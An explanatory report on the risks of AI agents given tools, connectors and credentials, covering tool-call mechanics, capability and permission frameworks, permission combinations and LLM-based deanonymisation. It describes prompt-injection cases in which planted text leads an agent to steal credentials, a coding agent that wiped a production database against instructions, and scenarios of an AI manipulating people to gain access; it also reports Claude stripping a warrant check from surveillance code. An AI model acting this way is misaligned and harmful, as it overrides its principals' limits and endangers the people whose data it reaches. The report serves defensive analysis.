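# Risks from AI systems' access to information and tools, and limits on delegated agency

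## How AI systems come to read records and act

An organisation takes on risk when it lets an AI system read its records, operate its software and act in its name. Records are stored digital information about people or institutions, such as mail, staff files, health data or location logs. A system that can access records may disclose them, and one that can also send messages or move money may do so wrongly, either because an outsider has tampered with its input or because it makes a mistake. Limits on delegated agency are the rules and technical controls that people set on what such a system may do for them.

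AI systems in everyday use have already deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, according to *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Stein attributes these incidents to the systems having tools that allowed irreversible actions.

In an invented example, simpler but typical of such access, a company of 400 people runs an AI office assistant. The assistant reads the shared mailbox, which receives messages from customers, suppliers and strangers, and the staff records, which hold salaries, home addresses and sick leave. It also sends mail from the company's address and pays invoices of up to $5,000 each. The company is the assistant's principal, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts.

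### The model and the system around it

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. On its own, it cannot open a mailbox or pay an invoice. If someone asks it to pay one, it may well write that it has done so, even though no payment was made.

An AI system is a model and the software around it. That software assembles the text the model receives, keeps a memory between sessions and gives the model tools. A tool is any software function the system can call, such as one that reads a file, sends mail or makes a payment. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and using tools. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter definition from the programmer Simon Willison, in which an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

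Different parts of an AI system determine different properties of the agent. Stein argues that an agent's autonomy depends on how someone has configured it. The same coding agent can stop for a person's consent before each command or run a long series of commands from one prompt. The complexity of the goals an agent can pursue depends on the model and its memory. Its action space, the set of things it can do in the world, depends on its tools. For example, ChatGPT can open a user's Google Drive only if the user has switched on a Drive tool, a browser tool with login details, or a code tool with an access token.

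The company could therefore replace its assistant's model with a stronger one without changing what the assistant has access to, though the stronger model might use the same tools more effectively. By adding a single function, it could also turn a chatbot that only answers questions into one that moves money. The system can act on an error in the model's output only if it has a tool to do so. But as Stein concedes, a system without action tools can still be dangerous, because it can deceive a user who then acts on what it wrote.

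Tools vary greatly in how much they let an agent do. A function that pays invoices has a narrow and clear purpose. A tool that operates a web browser, or runs any code the model writes, lets the agent do whatever a person at the same keyboard could do, so it is hard to predict the agent's likely actions from a list of its tools.

### One tool call, step by step

Suppose the office assistant has to pay a $1,840 invoice that a supplier has mailed. OpenAI's developer guide divides a tool call into five steps, and Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the same process. For the invoice, the steps are as follows.

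1. The surrounding software sends the model a body of text. It holds the company's standing instructions, the task, the supplier's message, and a description of each available tool with the fields that tool expects.
2. The model produces a structured request: the name of the payment tool, the payee, the account number, the amount and the invoice number. So far nothing has happened outside the text.
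3. Ordinary software parses the request and runs the payment function. The function fetches the company's stored banking credential and contacts the bank. The model has no need to see the credential.
4. The bank's reply, a confirmation or an error, comes back as text, and the software adds it to what the model has already received.
5. The model processes the longer text and produces either another tool request or a closing message.

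Anthropic's guide states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Some tools, such as web search, run on the provider's servers, while others run inside the customer's application. In either case, the model's request passes through conventional code, which can block it before it reaches a system such as a bank's.

Pirch and colleagues write the process as an algorithm. The software keeps a message list, M, which starts with a system prompt followed by the prompt that set the task. The software builds the system prompt from the agent's instructions, memory, tool descriptions and session history. On each pass, it computes x = LLM(M), the model's output given the list so far, and appends x to M. If x is a tool request, the software runs the tool and appends the result as well. The loop stops when the model's output indicates that the task is complete or after a fixed maximum number of passes.

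The list only grows during a task, so anything a tool returns stays in it. If the assistant opens a staff file to find out who manages a department, the manager's salary and home address enter the list along with the name, and either could appear in a later email. Pirch and colleagues warn that intermediate messages may hold sensitive data that nobody meant the user to see.

The loop can also start automatically, on a timer or when a message arrives. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent products, found six whose deployed agents can respond to events such as a new email or a database change with no human involvement while the task runs. If the office assistant works this way, anyone who knows the shared mailbox's address can start it by sending an email.

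### Connectors and credentials

A connector is a ready-made package of functions that contact outside services, such as a bank or a mail server. Most connectors now follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard released in November 2024. An MCP server is a small program that offers one or more tools. The assistant's software requests a list of tools from the server, which returns each tool's name, description and expected inputs. When the model later produces a tool request, the software forwards it to the server in a standard format and receives the result.

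The Model Context Protocol specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them based on its context and the user's prompt. It also recommends that developers always let a human deny a call, but the protocol cannot enforce this. Companies routinely combine servers from several authors in one session. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Clawed and Dangerous*, describe this as a supply-chain problem, because the system then includes independently written services from possibly untrusted parties.

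To reach a mailbox or a bank account, an AI system needs a credential, usually an API key (a long secret string that identifies the caller) or an access token. The Model Context Protocol makes authorisation optional. If developers implement it, servers reached over the web should accept tokens under OAuth, a common standard that lets a user grant a program limited access without sharing a password. Servers that run on the user's own machine should instead take credentials from the environment (the settings available to a program when it starts).

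The MCP server also connects to the service behind it. The specification does not cover how the server proves its identity to that service, as Stack Overflow (2026) explains in an article for developers, and the data and functions available can depend on the API key. In practice, much of an agent's access comes from this connection. If an administrator at the 400-person company supplies a key that opens every staff file, the assistant can open every staff file, even if its only task is to look up telephone extensions. The records system checks that the key is valid and returns the file, whether or not the company meant to permit that.

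Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes a feature that lets an administrator authorise a connector once for the whole organisation, so employees don't each have to make the choice. Staff inherit access through the groups they already belong to, and the connector is live at their first login. Skipping individual set-up saves employees time, but it also removes an occasion when they might have asked what the connector could reach.

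### Why text from outside can steer the system

Conventional software can keep commands separate from data. A payroll program treats the contents of a name field as a name, whatever someone types into it. A language model has no such boundary. The company's standing instructions, an employee's request and the body of a stranger's email all reach it as text in the same list, and a model that follows written instructions may follow them wherever they appear. A Model Context Protocol (2026) post on safety labels for tools says that models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from those an attacker has embedded in a web page, an email or a calendar event.

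Models do not reliably ignore planted instructions. A model may disregard one many times and follow it once, and nobody can say in advance which wording will succeed. Better products have not solved this by separating trusted data from untrusted data. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used open-source agents, one of them designed with security as a main goal, and found that all four put both kinds of data into a shared context. Several such agents also include warnings in the system prompt, but the model processes these warnings as text, and later text can override them.

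Prompt injection is text, placed in material an AI system reads, that makes the system follow someone other than its principal. Chen and colleagues call it indirect when the text arrives through retrieved content or a tool's output. In their example, a programmer asks an agent to summarise recent problem reports on a software project, and one report contains hidden instructions to read the programmer's cloud credentials, send them to an outside address and delete the project's history. The agent runs with the programmer's privileges, so each step executes as a normal local action and looks like a legitimate tool call in the logs. The scenario is hypothetical, but researchers have demonstrated a similar attack using a malicious description in a Google Calendar event, together with an MCP calendar server and a tool that runs code.

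To steal data by this route, an attacker needs an agent that has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can send information out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The office assistant meets all three conditions, since the staff records are private, the shared mailbox accepts mail from anyone, and the assistant can write to any address. The tools that search the mailbox and read staff files each look harmless on their own. The Model Context Protocol maintainers therefore treat risk as a property of the whole session. A company that approves its connectors one by one can miss risks that come from combining them. The payment tool adds another danger, because an attacker could plant an instruction to send money as easily as one to send data.

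### How widely organisations grant such access

Stein collected 177,436 agent tools from 19,388 public MCP servers created between November 2024 and February 2026 to find out how many tools only read and how many act. A language model sorted the tools by their direct effect. Fourteen human experts checked samples and agreed with its labels 81% of the time.

| Kind of tool | What it would do for the office assistant | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
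|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Read the mailbox or a staff file | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | Compare an invoice with an order | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | Send mail or pay an invoice | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Half of the published tools only read, but developers mostly install the ones that act. Action tools rose quickly from 27% of downloads at the start of the period to 65% at the end, and from 21% to 71% among tools from registered companies. General-purpose tools that operate a browser or a whole computer account for much of the rise.

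The 65% is a rough indication of what developers equip agents to do. It does not measure the share of agents' behaviour that changes something, because a download records only an installation, and nobody knows how often the installed tool then ran. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download figures. The method counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server, so a person who installs a mail connector only to search old messages also adds to the total for sending. "Action" covers minor file edits as well as bank transfers. The trend towards action is large enough to hold despite these problems.

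The office assistant is also not typical of what the study found. Software development and other IT work account for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads, while business management, finance and customer service together account for 18% of the tools and 5% of server downloads. The number of public servers that could execute payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. All these figures exclude private connectors. A firm that links an assistant to its own payroll system has little reason to publish the code, so office access is probably more extensive than these figures show.

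Staufer and colleagues surveyed 30 finished agent products, 20 of which support MCP. Thirteen are platforms for automating business tasks, and eight of those act by connecting to customer databases and updating records. The survey does not measure what proportion of all agents can act, because it included only systems with write access, meaning the ability to change things on a computer. It also included only products that need minimal configuration and no software engineering expertise, so a company of 400 could buy something close to the office assistant without hiring a programmer. HubSpot's Breeze, one of the platforms, requires a person to approve actions by default, but agents on it that start automatically can run in the background without approval.

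More recent figures come from companies with products to sell. In July 2026 Anthropic listed over 950 MCP servers in the directory for its Claude assistant and reported that millions of people used them every day. It also reported over 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's developer kits, four times the level at the start of the year, although automated installations can inflate this figure. *Island flags security concerns in nearly half of MCP servers* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a scan by the software vendor Island that covered 475,865 tools in 33,563 server builds. Island and Stein used different counting methods, so the gap between their totals does not measure growth. Neither count records how much data the tools' credentials give access to, which for the 400-person company could be a single mailbox or every staff file.

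## Capability, access and permission

Giving an AI office assistant a credential that opens every staff file, rather than one mailbox, changes what its model can affect but not how skilled the model is. People often use "capability" for both, which makes it hard to say what a company has limited when it takes a tool away.

### Definitions

Two publications from Apollo Research, a London organisation that evaluates AI systems, separate these ideas. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2024) defines an affordance as a resource or opportunity available to a system for affecting the world. The office assistant's affordances include the mail tool, the bank connection, the staff files, and the employees who read its messages and may act on them.

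Sharkey and colleagues distinguish three sets of behaviour. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it could do right now with the affordances it has. Its reachable capabilities are its contextual capabilities plus whatever it could do with affordances it might obtain from its present position. A chat model that is saved on a disk but not loaded has the absolute capability to hold a conversation, but not the contextual capability. A model that cannot add two six-digit numbers on its own but can browse the web could find an online calculator, so the addition is a reachable capability.

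The sets are nested, with C ⊆ R ⊆ A. When the company connects its assistant to the bank, C and R grow while A stays the same. When the company switches to a stronger model, A grows, and C and R usually grow too.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) uses "capability" on its own to mean something close to absolute capability: what a system can do under ideal conditions, with sufficient resources and testers who draw out its best performance. Philosophers similarly distinguish between people's generic and specific capabilities. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) gives the example of "Jian can hit a homerun", which is generic, and the claim that Jian can hit one on the next pitch, which is specific. The parallel is loose, because a specific capability depends on an occasion and a contextual one depends on the available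 affordances, but in both cases a person or system can have the general ability and lack the means to use it.

A permission is an authorisation to use an affordance in a given way. The assistant's payment tool is an affordance, and the rule that it may pay invoices of up to $5,000 each is a permission. Access is the set of records, tools and accounts that a system can reach, whether or not it has permission to use them.

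Capability is harder to establish than access or permission. Behavioural tests can show that a system is able to do something, but as Sharkey and colleagues point out, they cannot conclusively show that it is unable to. A system may also have a capability it rarely displays. A chatbot that usually refuses harmful requests has what they call a propensity to refuse, but a user who finds the right wording can still get a harmful answer.

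Records also make it harder to separate capability from affordance. A model with no hacking skill may acquire some if its prompt contains the documentation for a hacking tool. Sharkey and colleagues count standing prompts as part of the system, so by their definitions a payroll manual pasted into an assistant's instructions raises the assistant's absolute capability. If the assistant instead fetches the manual from a shared drive, it is only using an affordance, though the risk to the company's payroll is much the same.

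### Acting on the deployment instead of the capability

Stix and colleagues propose a way to reduce the risk of losing control of AI systems without first settling which capabilities are dangerous. Their framework covers deployment context, affordances and permissions. Deployment context combines the environment in which a system works with how people use it there.

They give three reasons for setting capabilities aside, all of them disagreements among experts at the time they wrote.

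- Experts did not agree on which capabilities matter. The International AI Safety Report and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI both named deception and self-replication, but the report added others, including persuasion and offensive hacking.
- They did not agree on what those capabilities consist of. Researchers disputed, for example, whether a system must be able to copy itself before autonomous replication becomes a danger.
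- They had no settled thresholds. Anthropic set one at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Google DeepMind set one by how far a system had already accelerated AI development. Neither company framed its threshold in terms of loss of control.

Several moderate capabilities might also be dangerous together, and Stix and colleagues found no agreed way to account for that.

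The framework relies on decisions that the organisation deploying a system can make itself. For each affordance, the organisation should consider whether the task requires it and what else it would make possible. The organisation should then limit permissions to the minimum the task needs, a rule known as least privilege, and weigh the benefit of a wider permission against any loss of human oversight. It should also consider whether a future system might manipulate users into granting it more permissions. Stix and colleagues recommend repeating the assessment at set intervals and whenever the risk changes. The 400-person company could do most of this in an afternoon with a list of tools and credentials, but it has no practical way to measure its model's capacity for deception.

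The framework helps less in deciding where to be strictest. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction there could cause severe harm and spread too fast for people to stop it. They name critical infrastructure, the military and AI research. The first two come partly from a review of 130 works. It yielded only 12 loss-of-control scenarios concrete enough to compare, including two about infrastructure and two about military use. They also don't count an event as "loss of control" if it causes less than roughly $1.4 billion in damage. A leak of 400 people's salaries and sick leave falls far short of that, so a personnel office would probably not count as high-stakes. The questions about affordances and permissions still apply there, since none of them depends on the size of the possible loss.

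### One model in two deployments

Stix and colleagues compare a military AI system that scans and transliterates archival documents with one that forms part of an active targeting system. If both contain the same model, their absolute capabilities may be identical, and testing the model alone would not reveal the difference between the systems. Their contextual capabilities differ greatly because only the targeting system can influence where weapons are aimed.

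*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) defines an agent's efficacy as its ability to perceive and causally affect its environment. The paper grades efficacy from 0 to 5, using a matrix that combines how much control the agent has over outcomes in that environment with how consequential the environment is for human life and well-being.

| How much the agent can change | Simulated environment | Mediated environment | Physical environment |
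|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it only observes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A little | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| A substantial amount, with lasting effect | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Nearly everything | 3 | 4 | 5 |

In a mediated environment, an agent affects the world only through people who interpret or carry out its output, while in a physical environment it acts on objects directly. An agent with slight control over physical machinery therefore scores the same as one with substantial influence over people's decisions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that one model's profile may vary greatly with its environment and tools, so a single risk rating for the model would be too strict for some deployments and too lax for others.

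The office assistant is hard to place in the matrix because when it pays a supplier $1,840, no person mediates the payment and no physical object is involved. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish environments partly by whether actions in them persist and can be reversed, and by those criteria a bank transfer is closer to a physical action than to a simulated one. They present the matrix as initial guidance and suggest that speed, scale and reversibility could be added as dimensions.

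The row of zeros covers only agents that produce no output for anyone. Such an agent can hardly harm the staff whose files it reads. Once it answers an employee's question, though, it is working in a mediated environment, and the answer might contain a colleague's medical history. A product setting labelled "read-only" usually means that the system cannot alter the records, but people still read and act on what it writes, so the setting does not place it in the row of zeros.

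### An affordance without a permission, and the reverse

Stix and colleagues show that an AI system's affordances and permissions can vary separately, and that it needs both before it can act as authorised. For example, a system may be able to open a social media site and read posts there without having permission to publish, or it may have permission to publish but no way to reach the site.

When an AI system has access to something it lacks permission to use, much depends on how the permission is enforced. Suppose an assistant's only task is to look up telephone extensions, but its access key opens every staff file. It can then read salaries, and only a sentence in its instructions forbids it. Stix and colleagues cite a coding system that wiped a production database after its user had told it to change nothing. A key restricted to the telephone directory would make the assistant's access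 match its permission, because the records system would refuse any other request.

Stix and colleagues do not keep this distinction entirely clear. They define permissions as authorisations, but also describe them in terms of whether developers have "enabled" a system to use its capabilities. On the second reading, a key that opens every file would be a permission to read every file, and the company could no longer say that its assistant had overstepped. It is more useful to treat permission as a rule about what the system may do and access as a fact about what it can do. An administrator can then compare the two and look for places where access is wider than permission.

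The reverse situation, in which a system has permission but lacks access, can also create risk. Suppose the company authorises the assistant to pay invoices but has not yet installed the bank connector. The assistant cannot pay any until someone installs it, perhaps months later and for another purpose. The old permission then takes effect without a fresh decision. A review should therefore also cover permissions that a system cannot currently use.

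### Two meanings of access

"Access" can refer to what an AI system can reach or to who may use the system. Sharkey and colleagues use it in the second sense when they say deployment decisions determine who gets access, when, and to what. So does *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), which concerns what outside auditors may examine. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, an auditor can also inspect the model's internal workings. An auditor who can train the model further can search for harmful capabilities that ordinary use does not reveal. Even an auditor with all of this access might not know which staff files a particular customer has connected to the model.

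The assistant's access to data interacts with people's access to the assistant. If the assistant can open every staff file and all 400 employees may question it, each of them may be able to learn every colleague's salary through it, even though the records system would block a direct request. To prevent this, the software must check each request against the employee's own rights as well as the assistant's. Outsiders can also use the assistant to a lesser extent, through prompt injection in the shared mailbox.

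Sharkey and colleagues count the number of people a system interacts with as one of its affordances. A chatbot that moves from ten testers to a million customers might influence far more people, even if it has no new tools. The researchers recommend an audit before any such expansion, as they do before a company adds a tool.

### An agent that approves other people's access

Suppose the company sets up a second agent to handle requests for staff files. The agent sees each requester's name, job title and stated reason, and approves or refuses the request, but it cannot open any files itself. A review of which sensitive records each agent can read would find none for this agent and might class it as low-risk, even though it could expose every file in the system by approving the wrong request.

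Parisel (2026) calls this gatekeeping in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* and argues that permission reviews can miss it. The definitions above cover this case if the company applies them fully, because the power to approve is an opportunity to affect the world and therefore an affordance. The mistake is to list only data in the inventory. The agent's reachable capabilities may even include reading the files, if it can approve a request from an account that forwards them to it.

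Parisel proposes counting an agent's "effective autonomy" as its own actions plus those of the agents it can influence. In his graph, one agent points to another if it can write something the other reads or if the two can communicate, provided their combined actions span a large enough part of the organisation. The distance between two resources starts at 2^−(2D+1), where D is the depth of the lowest branch of the organisation chart that contains both. Two resources that share only the company as a whole (D = 0) have a starting distance of 1/2, and two in the same top-level department (D = 1) have one of 1/8. A multiplier between 1 and 2 then increases the distance for sensitive resources, including those with gatekeeping power.

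These weights and the cut-off for drawing an arrow are policy choices. Parisel describes the graph as a way to screen configurations. An arrow shows that influence is possible, not that one agent has steered another. For the company, the graph would mainly be useful for showing the approving agent on the same chart as the files it controls.

### Harmless permissions that are harmful together

The office assistant's access to both staff records and outside mail creates a danger that neither permission creates alone. Spera (2026) proves a general version of this point in *Safety is Non-Compositional*.

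The proof needs only three items, which in the office case are the ability to read staff records (r), the ability to send outside mail (m), and the disclosure of staff data to an outsider (d). There is one rule, {r, m} → d, which applies only when r and m are both present. To find everything a set of abilities makes possible, one starts with the set, adds the result of every rule whose conditions are all met, and repeats until nothing new appears. Spera calls the final set the closure, written cl. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden outcome, which here is d.

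- cl({r}) = {r}, so reading records alone is safe.
- cl({m}) = {m}, so sending mail alone is safe.
- cl({r, m}) = {r, m, d}, so the two together are unsafe.

Two safe sets can therefore combine into an unsafe one. This could not happen if every rule had only one condition, because anything the combined set made possible would already be possible with one of the two sets alone.

The company might split the work between two assistants, one that reads records and one that sends mail. Spera shows that a group of agents is unsafe exactly when their pooled abilities contain a minimal unsafe set, meaning an unsafe set that becomes safe if any one element is removed. Under the rule above, the pair is still unsafe because together they can do both tasks. If the company is confident that the assistants cannot exchange information, it can add a channel between them, c, as a third condition, so that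 the rule becomes {r, m, c} → d. The pair is then safe unless they gain a channel, such as a shared folder. Parisel would treat even a one-way channel for handing over tasks as two-way, because the reply can carry data or planted instructions back.

In Spera's model, removing an ability from a safe set never makes the set unsafe. This simplifies a company's decisions about what to remove, but the model leaves out safeguards. If one of the assistant's tools alerts a manager to unusual payments, removing it makes the assistant more dangerous. The model cannot represent this because its rules only ever add possibilities.

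A computer can check one proposed set quickly by applying the rules until they produce nothing new. Checking combinations by hand is much slower, since twenty tools form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Writing the rules is harder, because the method can detect only outcomes that someone has thought to forbid. A single tool that runs arbitrary code may supply r, m and c at once.

Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades, but claims that the formal treatment for AI agents is new. The central proof is short and easy to verify. A secondary theorem, that deciding whether a given set is minimally unsafe is coNP-complete, deserves less trust. Problems of that kind are thought to have no fast general solution, yet the paper's own algorithm can quickly settle this one by computing the closure of the set and then of each version with one element missing.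 Spera works for a company that sells AI for customer service and has a provisional patent on the method.

The paper also reports that 42.6% of 900 recorded multi-tool tasks contained a step that needed several inputs together. This measures how common such dependencies are, and most are harmless. In Spera's example, an agent can book a flight only once it has both a price and a visa check. The figure comes from one team's automated labelling of two datasets, and checks on two more are still to come.

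"Unsafe" here means only that a harmful outcome is possible. By that standard, a human personnel manager is also unsafe, since she can read salaries and send email. Companies accept this because she can be held to account and is unlikely to obey instructions in a stranger's message. A company can be much less sure that the office assistant would ignore such instructions. The company can use the theorem to identify which combinations to examine, but whether to allow one still depends on how likely the assistant is to misuse it and what other safeguards are in place.

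### Access that nobody granted

All of these cases assume that a system keeps to the affordances it was given, but a sufficiently capable one might not. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a dangerous system whose only contact with the world is a terminal through which researchers talk to it. The system might manipulate the researchers into connecting it to the internet. Stix and colleagues concede that future systems may persuade or compel people to give them more permissions, or get around the limits in ways nobody can foresee.

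The definitions still apply when a system obtains access for itself. Its reachable capabilities include what it could do with affordances it has yet to obtain, and access it takes for itself is still access without permission. But this makes it harder to manage affordances without considering capability. Sharkey and colleagues first present the two as independent, but later note that they may rise together in very capable systems, which are more attractive to thieves and better able to copy themselves elsewhere. To know whether a limit will hold, a company needs some estimate of how well the system can persuade people and find flaws in software. Stix and colleagues found no agreement on these capabilities, among others.

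Part of this difficulty predates AI. As Parisel recounts, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed that unless a computer system's designers restrict how rights can change, it is generally hard to determine whether a user could eventually acquire a given right through a series of permitted steps. A list of current permissions therefore does not establish what a user could do later, even if nobody is deceived and no software fails.

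The objection is therefore a stronger argument against relying on limits than against having them. A system needs some route to new access, such as a person with the authority to grant it, a credential left within reach or a fault in a tool. If any of the 400 employees can add a connector at the assistant's suggestion, the assistant could reach whatever those connectors open. If only two administrators can add one, and neither takes requests from the assistant, it has far fewer people to persuade. Such limits offer less protection as systems become more capable. They help most with an assistant of ordinary ability, which could expose the staff records without any special skill if its key already opens them all.

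## What records reveal about people

An AI system with access to records can work out things about people that no single record contains. Suppose the 400-person company runs a staff survey without names. Each reply gives the person's department, sex, years of service and opinion of management. The office assistant can read both the replies and the staff files. It could match one reply to the only woman in accounts with six years of service, conclude from her comments that she wants another job, and add her to a list of employees likely to leave.

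The assistant has performed three operations. Linking joins records about the same person, here the survey reply and the staff file. Inference derives a fact that no record contains, such as the employee's wish to leave. Sorting groups or ranks people by the facts found, and usually affects them most directly because a manager acts on the list. If the assistant matched the reply to the wrong employee, the list will name her too, and a manager who sees only the list cannot detect the mistake.

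### How few facts identify a person

Information theory measures identifying facts in bits. Each bit halves the number of people who fit a description, so singling out one person among N takes log₂ N bits. For 330 million people, roughly the population of the United States, that is about 28.3 bits. A fact true of a fraction p of the population supplies −log₂ p bits.

| Fact | Share of people with the same value | Bits |
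|---|---|---|
| Date of birth, over a span of 78 years | 1 in 28,500 | 14.8 |
| Sex | 1 in 2 | 1.0 |
| Postal area of 10,000 people | 1 in 33,000 | 15.0 |
| All three | 1 in 1.9 billion | 30.8 |

The total exceeds the requirement by 2.5 bits. Adding the bits is correct only if the facts are independent, meaning that one does not help predict another, and if people are evenly spread over the possible values. Neither condition holds exactly. In a university town, for example, thousands of residents were born within a few years of each other, so a date of birth distinguishes them less well.

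A record with enough bits can still fit more than one person. A postal area of 10,000 people has about 57,000 possible combinations of birth date and sex, and the chance that nobody else there shares a given person's combination is about e^(−10,000/57,000), or 84%. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that 87% of Americans had a unique combination of postal area, birth date and sex. If a record gives only the year of birth instead of the full date, about 64 people in the postal area fit it.

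The company's survey distinguishes 20 departments, two sexes and ten bands of service, which gives 400 possible combinations for 400 employees. That provides the 8.6 bits needed to single out one person in 400, but on the same assumptions only about 37% of employees would be alone in their combination. For those employees, leaving names off the form does not hide their identity from a reader who has the staff files.

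People are even easier to identify from their movements. De Montjoye and colleagues found that four records of where and when a person was were enough to single out 95% of the people in a mobile phone dataset. To learn the name of someone singled out this way, somebody still has to link the trail to a record that includes names, such as an address register.

### Identifying people from what they write

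Linking records on a large scale used to require matching fields. Narayanan and Shmatikov, for example, used a few film preferences to link anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb. Ordinary writing has no such fields, so a person had to read it to find a link.

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models could infer personal details from what people write. In one example, a commuter complains of getting stuck at a junction "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer came from Melbourne, where this manoeuvre is particularly common. The researchers labelled 520 public Reddit profiles by hand for eight attributes, including age, income, location and relationship status. The best of nine models matched their label on its first guess about 85% of the time, at 1/100 of the cost and in 1/240 of the time of human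 labellers.

The 85% figure measures agreement with the researchers' own judgement, because nobody asked the Reddit users to confirm their details. The researchers had also picked forums where people were likely to mention personal details. However, the human labellers could see the forum names and search the web for hard cases, while the models saw only the comments. Anonymisation software did not stop the models from inferring personal details, because it left in the regional slang and other small clues they used.

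In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could identify people by name from details in their posts. The test covered 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. After removing names and other direct identifiers, the researchers gave an agent with web search a summary of each user's posts. The agent named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

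The researchers also tried the agent on 33 interviews with scientists, from a set that Anthropic had published with some details removed. They judged that it had identified nine of the scientists, though they could not fully verify the matches.

The agent relied on commercial search engines, so these tests could not show how much of its success came from the model. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a four-step pipeline.

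1. A language model extracts identifying details from a person's posts, such as jobs, interests and places.
2. Software converts the details into a list of numbers that represents their meaning, and finds the candidates whose lists are most similar.
3. A language model compares the shortlisted candidates with the original and picks one or none.
4. A confidence score determines whether the pipeline reports the match or abstains.

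The researchers set the cutoff score so that 99% of reported matches were correct (the precision), then measured the share of findable people that the pipeline identified (the recall).

| Matching task | Candidates | Recall at 99% precision | Recall with the older Netflix method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A LinkedIn profile to a Hacker News account | about 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| One Reddit user's posts in different film forums | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
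| One Reddit user's posts before and after a one-year gap | 10,000 | about a third | close to 0% |

In the LinkedIn test, the similarity search alone reached only 4.4%, so most of the gain came from the model's comparison of candidates. The 45.1% figure is uncertain, because a separate analysis of how results change with the number of candidates gives 33.0% for a pool of the same size. In the film test, people who had written more were easier to match. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

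People who post a link to their LinkedIn profile are not trying to hide, so the pipeline would probably work less often on people who are. Lermen and colleagues accept this, but expect the rate of wrong guesses to stay about the same. Even then, a much smaller share of the matches could be correct, because every person in the LinkedIn test had an account in the pool. The 987 searches produced about 445 correct matches and four or five wrong ones. If only one person in a hundred had an account in the pool, the same rates would produce four or five correct matches and four or five wrong ones.

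### Documented use by governments

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes surveillance operations that the company found among users of its Claude models and shut down between January and July 2026. In Mali, a consultant who probably worked with the state intelligence service used Claude to do most of the engineering for a platform covering about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. The platform can recognise a voice across different SIM cards and match people against the national biometric register. An officer can enter any phone number and receive a dossier written by a language model.

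Malian law requires a court order for some of these records. The consultant had Claude remove the warrant check from the component that writes the dossiers. The platform runs on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant's account.

According to Anthropic, an intelligence unit in China that monitors religious groups has shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office, which uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Its files cover Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhist organisations and private citizens, and the template for each file includes facts that officials could use to pressure the person.

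Other cases mainly involved sorting information. An Iranian unit analyzed 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. A Chinese police academy student had Claude produce a report that named ten private citizens for "control", which can mean coercive questioning or close monitoring. Claude refused the student's first request but complied after further prompting. It also refused the Iranian units' explicit profiling requests but helped with much of their surveillance software, perhaps because code for a browser extension looks like ordinary programming.

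These accounts come from Anthropic, which is describing misuse of its own product, and outsiders cannot check its attributions. Anthropic presents the cases as its most notable, not as typical misuse. It has only low or medium confidence in some of the links it draws to the Chinese state, and it says little about what happened to the people named. The cases are good evidence that officials and contractors use language models in this work, but not of how common the practice is.

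### Buying data without a warrant

Mali's platform intercepts communications. In the United States, government agencies can buy much of the information they want. Phone apps, websites and credit bureaus supply data to brokers, who compile it into profiles and sell them.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of a customer's location history. The Court extended this reasoning to shorter periods in *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026). Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* explains that agencies argue the warrant requirement applies only when they compel a company to disclose records. They buy location data from brokers without a warrant, court order or subpoena. Critics call this the data broker loophole.

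A brief by two civil liberties groups, ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), gives examples of the military buying data about people. The Defense Intelligence Agency has acknowledged buying location data from smartphones in the United States, which its staff can search with only internal approval. Special Operations Command bought access to Locate X, a tool that lets a user draw a shape on a map, see every tracked phone inside it and follow one of them elsewhere. Location data may come without names, but a phone that is at the same address every night is not hard to link to a resident. Several military agencies have also bought internet traffic records that can show which sites a person visits.

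Congress has not closed the loophole. In 2024, the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have banned government purchases of some data that otherwise requires a warrant, but the Senate did not take it up. Similar bills are pending. A 2024 policy for the intelligence agencies calls for extra protection of "sensitive" commercial data, but as Just Security points out, it lets each agency decide which datasets qualify.

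### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

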